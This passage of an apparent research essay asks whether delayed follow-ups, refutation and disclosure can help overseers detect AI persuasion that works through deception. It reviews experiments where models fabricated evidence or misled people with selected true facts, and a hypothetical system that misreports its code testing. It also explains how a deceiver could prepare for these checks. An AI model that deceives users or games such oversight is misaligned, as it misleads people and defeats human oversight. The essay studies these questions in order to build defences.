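What she should do is less clear if she learns that the log was worthless but has forgotten that her belief came from it. Harman thought that people in the debriefing experiments keep their beliefs because they don't keep track of what those beliefs depend on. Someone who doesn't see the connection hasn't come to think that her reasons were bad, so she hasn't broken his rule.

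That description is plausible for an ordinary person months after a conversation. It is less convincing for the students in the laboratory, who learned that the evidence was fictitious soon after reading it. They still remembered the case studies but underestimated how much the studies had influenced them, which is easy to do when an explanation feels like one's own idea. They may have technically followed Harman's rule, but the researchers' random choice of case studies still determined what they believed.

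Harman's defence also doesn't cover readers of the warehouse story who know that the closet was empty. He was explaining why people may keep a belief, and these readers no longer hold the belief they are relying on. If asked whether there was paint in the closet, they would say no.

Where Harman's defence does apply, it concerns the person who holds the belief, not whoever persuaded her. An engineer who has forgotten the crash log and heard nothing against it is just as reasonable in keeping her belief if the system invented the log as she would be if the system had recorded it.

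## Whether beliefs produced by deception last

The argument from persistence works only if beliefs produced by deception last less often than beliefs produced honestly. To test this, an AI system could persuade engineers that a library leaks by showing each of them either a real crash log or an invented one, chosen at random. The two logs would be about equally convincing at first, and nobody would mention the library again until the researchers asked about it a month later.

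Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest is the study by Costello and colleagues in which AI models argued for and against conspiracy theories. Its dishonest persuader was about as effective at first as its more honest one, so in principle their effects could be fairly compared over time, but the study didn't measure beliefs again after a delay. A few other experiments did measure the effects of a dishonest method after a delay, but they didn't include an honest method for comparison.

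### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The July 2026 version of the paper covers four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked with an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers call these conditions *bunking* and *debunking*. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

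In Study 1, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) and debunking lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's, so their impressions of the conversation did not help them detect the deception.

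Neither persuader was strictly honest. Except in Study 3, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whether it argued for or against a theory. But standard GPT-4o seldom did so when it argued against one. In Study 2, about 4.5% of its supporting claims were false when it argued against a theory, compared with 22.8% when it argued for one. The table shows how far each model moved belief in the instructed direction.

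| Study and model | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

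Study 4 also included GPT-5.2, which tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of its bunking conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

In Study 1, 16% of people in the debunking condition moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% in the bunking condition, a difference the averages don't show. Study 4 found the same pattern. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. If large changes also last longer than small ones, honest persuasion would have an advantage at follow-up too, but the study can't test that.

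Part of the difference may come from the scale. Participants had to start at 40 or above to fall by 40 points, and at 60 or below to rise by 40. The average starting point was about 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

### Misleading with true statements

In Study 3, the researchers told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then had less than half its former effect, while debunking worked about as well as before. This compares separately recruited samples, and the researchers did not preregister Study 3, but the drop in bunking's effect is large.

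The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model promoted the theory as instructed, but bunking had only 64% of its Study 2 effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory account for the remainder.

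Bunking still often succeeded with mostly true claims. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting unrelated facts side by side so that they seemed connected.

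An AI system could do the same to the engineer. It might truthfully tell her that the library had a memory fault four years ago, that one of its two maintainers resigned in March, and that a large bank has just stopped using it. But it might leave out that the maintainers fixed the fault within a day, that the resignation was for family reasons, and that the bank replaced all of its software at once. She would wrongly believe that the library is unsafe, and would have no false statement to discover.

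A belief like this may be harder to dislodge than one that depends on a forged log. If the engineer looks up the old fault a month later, she will find that it was real, which will probably reassure her. A forged log can be exposed as soon as somebody asks the maintainers about it. Nobody has measured whether paltering outlasts fabrication, but rules against false claims could plausibly leave overseers with the deceptions that last longest.

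### What the corrections measured

After a bunking conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim in it.

One participant in Study 2 was undecided about whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, rating the theory 49 out of 100. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

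The averages moved in the same direction, but less dramatically. In Study 1 the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the bunking. In Study 2 it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. These beliefs were much easier to reverse than those in the experiments on belief perseverance. One reason may be that the second conversation included specific facts against the theory, as well as withdrawing the first one's evidence. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings to show that they had understood the warning.

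In Study 4, people in both the bunking and debunking conditions received a corrective conversation. It reversed the effect of bunking but left the effect of debunking in place. However, the debunking models usually argued for a true conclusion, and correcting their individual errors doesn't require arguing for the conspiracy theory. The difference may therefore depend more on which side was right than on how firmly or thoughtfully people held their new beliefs.

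All of this happened in one sitting, so it measures responsiveness and not persistence.

### Why there is no long-term comparison

Costello and colleagues measured belief before the conversation, immediately after it and again after the correction, and their methods include no later survey. Surveying the same people a month later would mainly show how long the correction lasted. The researchers could have left some people uncorrected, but those people might then have acted on a false belief or passed it on to others.

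The same problem arises in research on fake news. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people recruited through an Irish news site during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each had first read two of four invented news stories, for example that a vaccine developer was ignoring complications or that coffee protected people from severe symptoms. The researchers then told them in detail which stories were false. A week later, people were less likely to believe or remember those stories than in the original study.

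Greene and Murphy acknowledge that an experimenter might want to compare people who were debriefed with people who weren't, but they were unwilling to send anyone away with false information about the virus during a pandemic. They therefore debriefed everyone and used invented stories that people had not yet seen as the comparison. The comparison shows that little harm lasted after the debriefing. But false beliefs might have declined within a week anyway, and without an uncorrected group we can't tell how much of the decline was due to time.

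The problem is even greater in experiments that plant false childhood memories. *Unringing the bell* describes one by Oeberst and colleagues, in which parents helped to invent plausible events and interviewers encouraged participants to remember them. At the end of the third interview, the researchers tried to undo what they had planted by explaining that people can mistake photographs or family stories for their own memories. Any follow-up would again measure the combined effect of the deception and the remedy.

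Ethics is only part of the explanation. Greene and Murphy cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported debriefing participants about the specific falsehoods. Some researchers may therefore have sent participants home uncorrected, but they would still need to question them again later to measure whether the false beliefs lasted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for instance, studied manipulative AI conversations with 1,035 people and measured their beliefs only immediately afterwards.

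The evidence is uneven because researchers can follow people for two months after an honest AI has talked them out of a conspiracy theory, but can't ethically do the same after an AI has talked people into one. To study how long beliefs produced by deception last, they have to postpone the debriefing only briefly or deceive people about something fairly harmless.

### False feedback about people's own answers

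In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues postponed the debriefing by a week. They asked students at Lund University in Sweden for their views on 12 policies, such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. The students used a tablet to mark each answer on a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

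An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each student. The tablet had secretly moved two of these answers to the opposite side of the line, so that a student who had opposed a policy now seemed to have supported it. Half the students only had to read out the position shown on the screen. The other half also had to explain why they held it, which meant inventing reasons for a view they had never expressed, something psychologists call confabulation. Students in both groups could change an answer if it looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

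The students rated the same policies again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week later. The researchers told them about the deception only after that. The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. The researchers had chosen at random which answers to alter, so the unaltered ones provide a fair comparison:

| | Shift a few minutes later | Shift a week later | Share that remained |
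|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 36% |
| Experiment 2 | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 60% |

The shifts are measured on a 100-point scale, towards the position on the altered screen, and include the answers that students corrected. The shifts were larger among the altered answers that students accepted. In the first experiment, 73% of those answers had crossed to the other side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41% were on that side after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%. By comparison, only 11% to 17% of unaltered answers crossed the midpoint.

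This is about as clear a case of illegitimate influence as an experiment can provide. The tablet deceived the students about their own opinions without giving them any reason to think better of a policy, and it would have pushed a student with the opposite view just as far the other way.

#### Did explaining the false answer make it last?

Strandberg and colleagues found larger shifts among students who had explained the false answers they accepted. After a week, these students' answers were still about 20 points from where they had started, compared with about 10 points for students who had only read the answers aloud. This resembles the finding that people who explained a fictitious relationship kept believing in it more firmly.

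But explaining doesn't seem to have slowed the fading. In the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments, the explainers' shift fell from about 30 points to 20, and the others' from about 20 to 10. The explainers had more left because they had moved further to begin with.

Selection may also explain part of their advantage. Students who had to explain an altered answer were more likely to notice and correct it, and the comparison leaves out the corrected answers. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant.

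#### How far the result extends

The participants were mostly in their early twenties, and a week is a short delay. Political attitudes also differ from factual beliefs, since nobody can prove a student wrong to support free homework help by checking a log or asking a maintainer. Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the students as irrational. Someone who sees what looks like a reliable record of her own answer has some reason to conclude that she holds that view.

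The effects of false feedback don't always last. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment by Taya and colleagues that misled people about which faces they had preferred. The participants' preferences changed at first, but the researchers found no effect a week later. A later paper, *Depolarizing American voters*, claims only that such feedback makes people see themselves as more open to the competing candidates "at least momentarily".

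### False memories from a chatbot

An early experiment on AI comes closer to the engineer's situation because it used a chatbot to mislead people about facts. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Fifty of them then answered 25 questions from a "police chatbot" based on GPT-4, five of which contained false details. One asked whether there was a camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

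If a participant went along with the false detail, the chatbot praised the answer and elaborated on it. When one participant was unsure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it. Other groups answered the same misleading questions in a written survey or from a chatbot with a fixed script. A control group received no misleading questions before the memory test.

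The researchers tested everyone's memory of the video on the same day and again a week later. The table gives the average number of false details, out of five, that people said they had seen.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

In Chan and colleagues' study, the GPT-4 chatbot's effect relative to the control group fell from 1.28 false details to 0.82, a retention ratio of 64%. Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories from the chatbot "remained constant", and their number hardly changed, but the control group's number nearly doubled.

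In the Corbett and Tangen experiment, most of the narrowing came from the control group, and here all of it did. The control participants may have forgotten the video, or the memory test may have misled them, since it asked everyone about details such as the tattoo.

These ratios are rough because each group had about 50 people. The researchers also counted any answer above the midpoint of a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" as a false memory, which would include a participant who didn't remember a tattoo but guessed that there had been one. Greene and Murphy point out that believing something happened is different from remembering it, but a lasting false belief is enough for the argument from persistence.

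Planted memories can also affect what people do. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* describes experiments in which researchers led people to believe that a certain food had made them ill as children. Those who came to believe that spoiled peach yogurt had made them ill ate less peach yogurt in an apparently unrelated taste test the following week.

#### A chatbot with a hidden aim

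A later experiment followed people for slightly longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong judged how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. They then discussed some of these cases with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to make their harsh judgements milder and their mild judgements harsher.

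The chatbot lowered harsh judgements from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and the average was 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. Mild judgements rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had any mild judgements. If we subtract the change in cases that people discussed only in a neutral way, the effect on harsh judgements was about 0.47 points at both times, so all of it seems to have lasted.

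That is probably too generous. The neutral cases started near the middle of the scale, so subtracting their change doesn't remove regression to the mean in judgements that started towards either end. The deception was also milder than in the other experiments, because the chatbot hid its aim but may have raised some good considerations.

### What these experiments imply for persistence

These experiments make it very hard to defend the argument from persistence by claiming that beliefs produced by deception normally collapse within days. After a week, between a third and two thirds of the average effect remained in the experiments with false feedback and the GPT-4 chatbot. By comparison, newspaper op-eds, which at least give readers arguments, kept about half of their effect after ten days.

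The false feedback experiments also allow a rough estimate of how many individual changes last, which is what the overseer needs. The share of accepted answers that crossed the midpoint, minus the share of unaltered answers that crossed it anyway, was 62% just after the deception and 29% a week later in the first experiment, and 54% and 30% in the second. About half of the changes therefore lasted a week. The true share could be somewhat lower, because students tended to accept changes to answers they were less sure of, and such answers are more likely to cross the midpoint without any deception.

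This limits how much a lasting belief could tell an overseer in a similar setting. The probability that a legitimate change lasts can't be more than 1, so

$$\frac{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{illegitimate})}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{illegitimate})}.$$

If half of illegitimate belief changes last, the likelihood ratio from seeing a change last is at most 2. An overseer who was 50% confident that the persuasion was legitimate would become 67% confident if every legitimate change lasted, and about 55% confident if 60% of them did.

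These results don't show whether deceptive persuasion lasts as long as honest persuasion. To find out, Strandberg and colleagues would also have had to give some students good arguments about the same school policies and question them a week later. Chan and colleagues would have needed a chatbot that described the robbery accurately. Comparing their results with the op-ed results can't isolate the effect of honesty, because the studies also differed in subject, audience and how the researchers measured the change.

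The deceptions that researchers can leave uncorrected may also be unusually likely to last. Participants were unlikely to meet anyone that week who would mention whether a robber in a video had a tattoo. A false claim about a vaccine or an encryption library matters to more people, so somebody is more likely to contradict it. The longest of these follow-ups was only about two weeks, while Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small effect of political persuasion after five to ten months. An effect that halves in a week could disappear by the end of the month or barely shrink further.

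Adding a delay to the conspiracy experiments wouldn't answer the question either, even if it were ethical. Bunking usually argues for a false conclusion and debunking for a true one. If the effects of bunking faded sooner, that might be because search engines and friends contradict false theories more often, rather than because people hold beliefs produced by deception less firmly. The two logs in the imagined experiment avoid this problem because both support the same conclusion.

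An experiment of that kind could be ethical if it used a harmless topic and true conclusions, and if the researchers debriefed everyone after the follow-up. But it would have to be large. Suppose honest and fabricated evidence both move belief by 12 points at first, and that after a month 40% of the shift remains in the honest group and 20% in the deceived group. The groups would then differ by 2.4 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need nearly 1,100 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

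## What to test besides durability

Even a large experiment comparing real logs with invented ones would only show how often each kind of belief lasts. An overseer who wants to know how the system persuaded one particular engineer can learn more by asking her other questions at the follow-up. Her belief should persist while she learns nothing new, and it should change when someone shows that her reasons are false or don't support the conclusion.

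### Combining persistence and responsiveness

A belief may last because its holder ignores all evidence against it, as an indoctrinated person does. A belief that changes at every challenge may belong to someone who agrees with whoever spoke last. Testing both whether a belief lasts and whether it responds to evidence helps to exclude these cases. The table gives a plausible cause for each combination of results.

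| | Moves when someone defeats the reasons | Stays when someone defeats the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts while she learns nothing new | She followed an argument and still accepts it | She has staked her reputation on the claim, or has explained it to herself so well that it no longer depends on the evidence |
| Fades while she learns nothing new | She followed an honest argument and then forgot it | The system flattered her or wore her down, and the effect passed |

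Honest persuasion can easily end up in the bottom left cell, as the COVID-19 fact-checks probably did. Dishonest persuasion can end up in the top left. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, the beliefs it created weakened once people heard a correction, so any that would have lasted a month belong in the top left cell.

The combination is better at detecting influence that did not work through reasons. If the engineer agreed because the system flattered her, showing her that the crash log is worthless should do little to change her belief, because it didn't depend on the log.

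The overseer can't test whether a belief responds to evidence once the belief has faded. But if she refutes the argument on the first day, she can't find out whether the belief would have lasted. Researchers can solve this by randomly choosing who hears the refutation immediately and who hears it a month later. With a single engineer, the overseer could instead ask on the first day, "If this log turned out to come from a different product, how likely would you think a leak was?" This question is easy to ask, but people may predict their own reactions badly.

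### Restating the reasons

At the follow-up, the overseer could ask the engineer to explain why the library leaks, without letting her reread the report. If she can describe how the library mishandles memory, she remembers the argument as well as its conclusion. If she can say only that the AI system found something, she is relying on trust or has forgotten the details.

This check measures what a person remembers and understands now, so it is unfair to someone who weighed good evidence and then reasonably forgot it. It can also pass someone who gives reasons that had nothing to do with why she holds the belief.

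The Swedish students who explained answers they had never given illustrate the second failure. Strandberg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were shown the rejected face as their choice and explained why they had preferred it. Researchers found no differences in meaning or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. An overseer listening to the engineer might have equally little evidence to judge by.

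Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of the "basing relation", which connects a belief to the reasons for which a person holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is thought by everyone else to have committed an eighth. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He later finds a complicated argument that proves it, and recognises that the argument is correct. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument could never have convinced him without the cards.

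The lawyer could restate the argument perfectly, and Lehrer thought the argument could give him knowledge even though it didn't cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed, and thought that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent only because of the cards, he doesn't know it. An overseer has a practical reason to side with Goldman. She wants to know what the system did to change the engineer's mind, and she can't learn that from a good argument that played no part in the change.

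### Learning how the persuasion worked

The overseer could also tell the engineer how the system persuaded her and ask whether she still believes the claim. For example, the system may have tested twelve versions of its report on a simulation of her and sent the most convincing one, or it may have left out two load tests that showed no leak.

One test is whether a new belief survives after people learn how they were persuaded. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, notes that manipulation often works covertly and hides the influencer's intentions. Influence that depends on secrecy should weaken after disclosure, whereas a sound explanation of a memory fault should remain convincing. In the conspiracy dialogues, telling people in advance that an AI wanted to change their minds made little difference, but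 this is a weaker test because it reveals the goal but not the method.

#### Christman's historical account of autonomy

The philosopher John Christman has a similar idea about autonomy, or what makes a person's desires and values her own. On some accounts, this depends only on whether she identifies with a desire now. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that it also depends on how the desire developed.

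*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes John Christman's conditions for autonomy. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

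Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. In the 2009 version, quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), the test is whether a person would be alienated from a value if she reflected critically on it in light of how she came to have it. She doesn't have to actually do this. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that she couldn't keep the value as part of an acceptable story of her life.

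Christman wrote mainly about desires and values, and in 1991 he left open whether his model applied to beliefs. If we extend it to beliefs, the engineer's belief is her own when she would not reject it after learning how she came to hold it, provided that nothing distorts her reflection. An overseer can use the disclosure check to test this.

It also avoids one criticism of Christman's account. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement, because someone who has never examined her commitments could still count as fully autonomous. An engineer who is told about the two missing load tests has to actually reflect.

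#### When manipulation affects the reflection too

A more serious objection is that manipulation can affect a person's reflection as much as her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this problem for accounts that rely on people's judgements about their own desires. Christman himself raised it against a similar view by Robert Young, arguing that severe enough conditioning could make someone keep identifying with a desire even after she learned where it came from.

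Suppose the engineer has used the same assistant every day for two years, and it has often told her that it leaves out confusing results for her own good. When the overseer reveals the missing load tests, the engineer may reply that the assistant was right to leave them out. She would then keep her belief despite the disclosure because the assistant has also shaped her view of what counts as fair persuasion.

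Christman answers by requiring that nothing distort the reflection. This is a reasonable condition in a theory of autonomy, but it makes the check less useful. The overseer would have to find out separately whether the assistant has distorted the engineer's judgement, which is part of what the overseer hoped to learn from the check. If the overseer asks the engineer to reflect on her own standards of fairness, that reflection may be distorted too, and so on without end. The objection matters less after one short conversation, which probably can't change a person's standards much.

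The engineer may also pass for the wrong reason if she acquired the belief well but now holds it dogmatically. Mele notes that Christman's rationality condition originally applied only to reflection on how the desire developed, and that Christman told him he wanted it to cover present rationality too.

Another difficulty in applying the account to beliefs is that the engineer can object to how the system treated her and still have good reason to believe what it told her. For example, it may have flattered her but also pointed to a fault that she then found in the code. The overseer should therefore ask separately whether she objects to the method and whether she still believes the claim.

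Disclosure can also lead people to abandon true beliefs. Warnings that ChatGPT was politically biased made people resist its arguments even when most economists agreed with them. The overseer can also disclose only what she knows. If nobody has discovered that the system hid two load tests, the engineer will hear an account that makes the persuasion seem innocent, and she will keep her belief.

### Refuting one premise at a time

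*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account on which, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the person would revise or abandon the belief if they lost that reason. This suggests showing the engineer that one of her premises is false and measuring how much her confidence in her belief drops.

A fall alone is hard to interpret. She may lower her rating out of politeness, or because one mistake makes her trust the whole report less. A comparison with an irrelevant mistake helps to separate these reactions from a response to the argument. Some engineers could learn that the crash log came from a different product, and others that the report gave the wrong release date for the library. Then

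$$\text{selectivity}=\text{fall after the relevant refutation}-\text{fall after the irrelevant one}.$$

If belief falls by 40 points in the first group of engineers and 5 in the second, the selectivity is 35 points, which suggests that the engineers' belief depended on the log. If it falls by 15 points in both groups, the selectivity is zero, and the engineers probably lowered their belief because the system had made a mistake.

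People can also have more than one sufficient reason for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four corner legs and a central leg that would hold it up if someone removed the others. An engineer who has read the log and also found the fault in the code will rightly keep her belief when the log turns out to be worthless, but her low selectivity would look like stubbornness. The overseer can ask what other reasons she has, but, as with the lawyer, she may name reasons that never supported the belief.

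Reasons can also change over time. The engineer may have first accepted the claim because of the log, then come to rely on a better argument from a colleague. The refutation would then test what supports her belief today, which may differ from what the system used to persuade her.

An argument that misleads with true statements is harder to catch this way because it has no false premise. If the system left out the load tests that found no leak, the overseer has to supply the missing fact.

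### An example from code review

An AI system has written a function that looks up customers in a database using whatever text a user types. A careless version would let an attacker type a database command instead of a name and read everyone's records. The system tells a human reviewer that the function is safe because it ran 10,000 simulated attacks and all of them failed. It also says that the function runs in two milliseconds, which has nothing to do with safety. The reviewer's confidence in the function's safety rises from 50% to 90%.

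Three weeks later, an overseer asks the reviewer how confident he is, without letting him see the transcript, and then asks for his reasons. She then shows him that the simulated attacks ran against an older version of the function, which removes the main support for the claim without showing that the code is unsafe. She instead tells a comparison group that the function takes nine milliseconds to run.

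The reviewer may have accepted the claim in any of these ways:

- *Honest argument:* he followed the reasoning, and the system had tested the wrong version by mistake.
- *Misleading argument:* he followed the reasoning, but the system knew it had tested the wrong version.
- *Mere deference:* he paid no attention to the reasoning and approved the code because the system is usually right.

The predictions below follow from the discussion above and are not experimental results.

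| Step | Honest argument | Misleading argument | Mere deference | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after three weeks | Still confident, unless he has forgotten | Still confident, unless he has forgotten | Still confident if he still trusts the system | All three |
| Giving reasons | Describes the simulated attacks | Describes the simulated attacks | Says that the system checked the code, or makes up a reason | Honest and misleading |
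| Learning that the attacks tested an older version | Falls to about 50% | Falls to about 50% | Falls somewhat, because the system made a mistake | Honest and misleading |
| Learning that the speed was wrong | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls somewhat, because the system made a mistake | Honest and misleading |

The rating after three weeks can't distinguish any of these cases from the others. The later steps may reveal deference, but none of them can distinguish the honest argument from the misleading one, because the reviewer has the same argument in mind in both cases. The only difference is what the system knew when it gave the argument.

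Telling him how the system persuaded him could distinguish deception from an honest mistake, since his trust should fall much more if he learns that the system knew about the wrong version. But the overseer would first have to find out what the system knew, perhaps from its records, and she would then have evidence of deception without needing his reaction.

How far confidence should fall when one reason is removed depends on the reasons that remain. Suppose the reviewer started at even odds that the code was safe and had two independent reasons to believe it, the simulated attacks and a filter that removes anything resembling a command. If each reason tripled his odds, they would have risen to 9 to 1, or 90%. Losing the attacks as evidence should bring them back to 3 to 1, or 75%. An overseer who expected him to return to 50% would wrongly call him unresponsive.

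Real reviewers also won't match either column exactly. Even a reviewer who follows the argument has to trust that the system ran the attacks, so learning that the system made an irrelevant mistake should lower his confidence a little. Deference may also be justified when a system has an excellent record.

### Delayed judgement in AI oversight

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". This definition sets a standard but doesn't provide a way to check whether a particular person's endorsement is authentic.

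Researchers have tested a form of delayed judgement in training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the problem that people usually rate an AI's advice before they know how it turned out. Their ratings therefore depend on their predictions, which the AI can influence. In simplified form,

$$\text{immediate value}=\sum_s b(s)\,U(s),\qquad \text{hindsight value}=\sum_s p(s)\,U(s).$$

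Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is how good the outcome would be for the user. $b(s)$ is the probability the user assigns to $s$ after talking to the AI, while $p(s)$ is a probability from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the AI said. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely says that it does, and the shopper is 90% convinced. The purchase's immediate value, calculated from the shopper's belief, is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, but after the shopper discovers the truth its value is −1.

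Liang and colleagues therefore trained models on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Another language model played the users and evaluators during training. The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people, whose task was to buy a product that met a given requirement and who could ask a chatbot about the product's hidden features. Participants rated the chatbot straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

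| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, even though one had led people into much worse decisions. Their second ratings differed because they had learned something in between, perhaps only moments after the first. The experiment therefore supports asking people to judge again after they get new evidence, but not waiting three weeks and repeating the question without any.

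The method also worked in an unusually convenient setting, because the researchers knew every product's features and could show buyers the correct outcome. For the database function, a simulated outcome would have to show whether an attack succeeds, and a simulation built on the false assumption that the function is safe would reward the wrong answer. Running attacks against the current version would provide better hindsight.

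### Practical limits

Waiting is harmful when a decision is urgent. If the function fixes a fault that attackers are already using, the company can't leave customers exposed for three weeks to see whether a reviewer changes his mind. It could approve the fix and still follow up a random sample of past approvals, which would help it spot a system that wins agreement from people who don't understand its arguments. Sampling doesn't protect against a single disastrous approval that nobody can reverse.

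A delay also means that the reviewer's answers may reflect what he learned after the original conversation as well as the conversation itself. In three weeks he may read the function again, hear about an attack on another company, or ask the same AI system to remind him why the code was safe. The overseer can ask what he has seen since, and researchers can include a control group, but neither can determine what he would have believed if he had learned nothing new.

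The checks can also interfere with each other. Explaining a belief can strengthen it, as in the experiment on firefighters, so the overseer should ask how confident the reviewer is before asking for his reasons. Defending the claim may also make him less willing to abandon it when she refutes the premise. Researchers could measure this effect by asking only half of the reviewers for their reasons.

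A skilled deceiver can prepare for most of these questions. It can give the reviewer short, vivid reasons that he will still remember after three weeks, and enough of them that refuting one makes little difference. An honest system may have to rely on something harder to repeat, such as a proof that works through 400 cases. If developers rewarded systems whenever reviewers could restate their reasons, they would favor whichever system had the simplest story.
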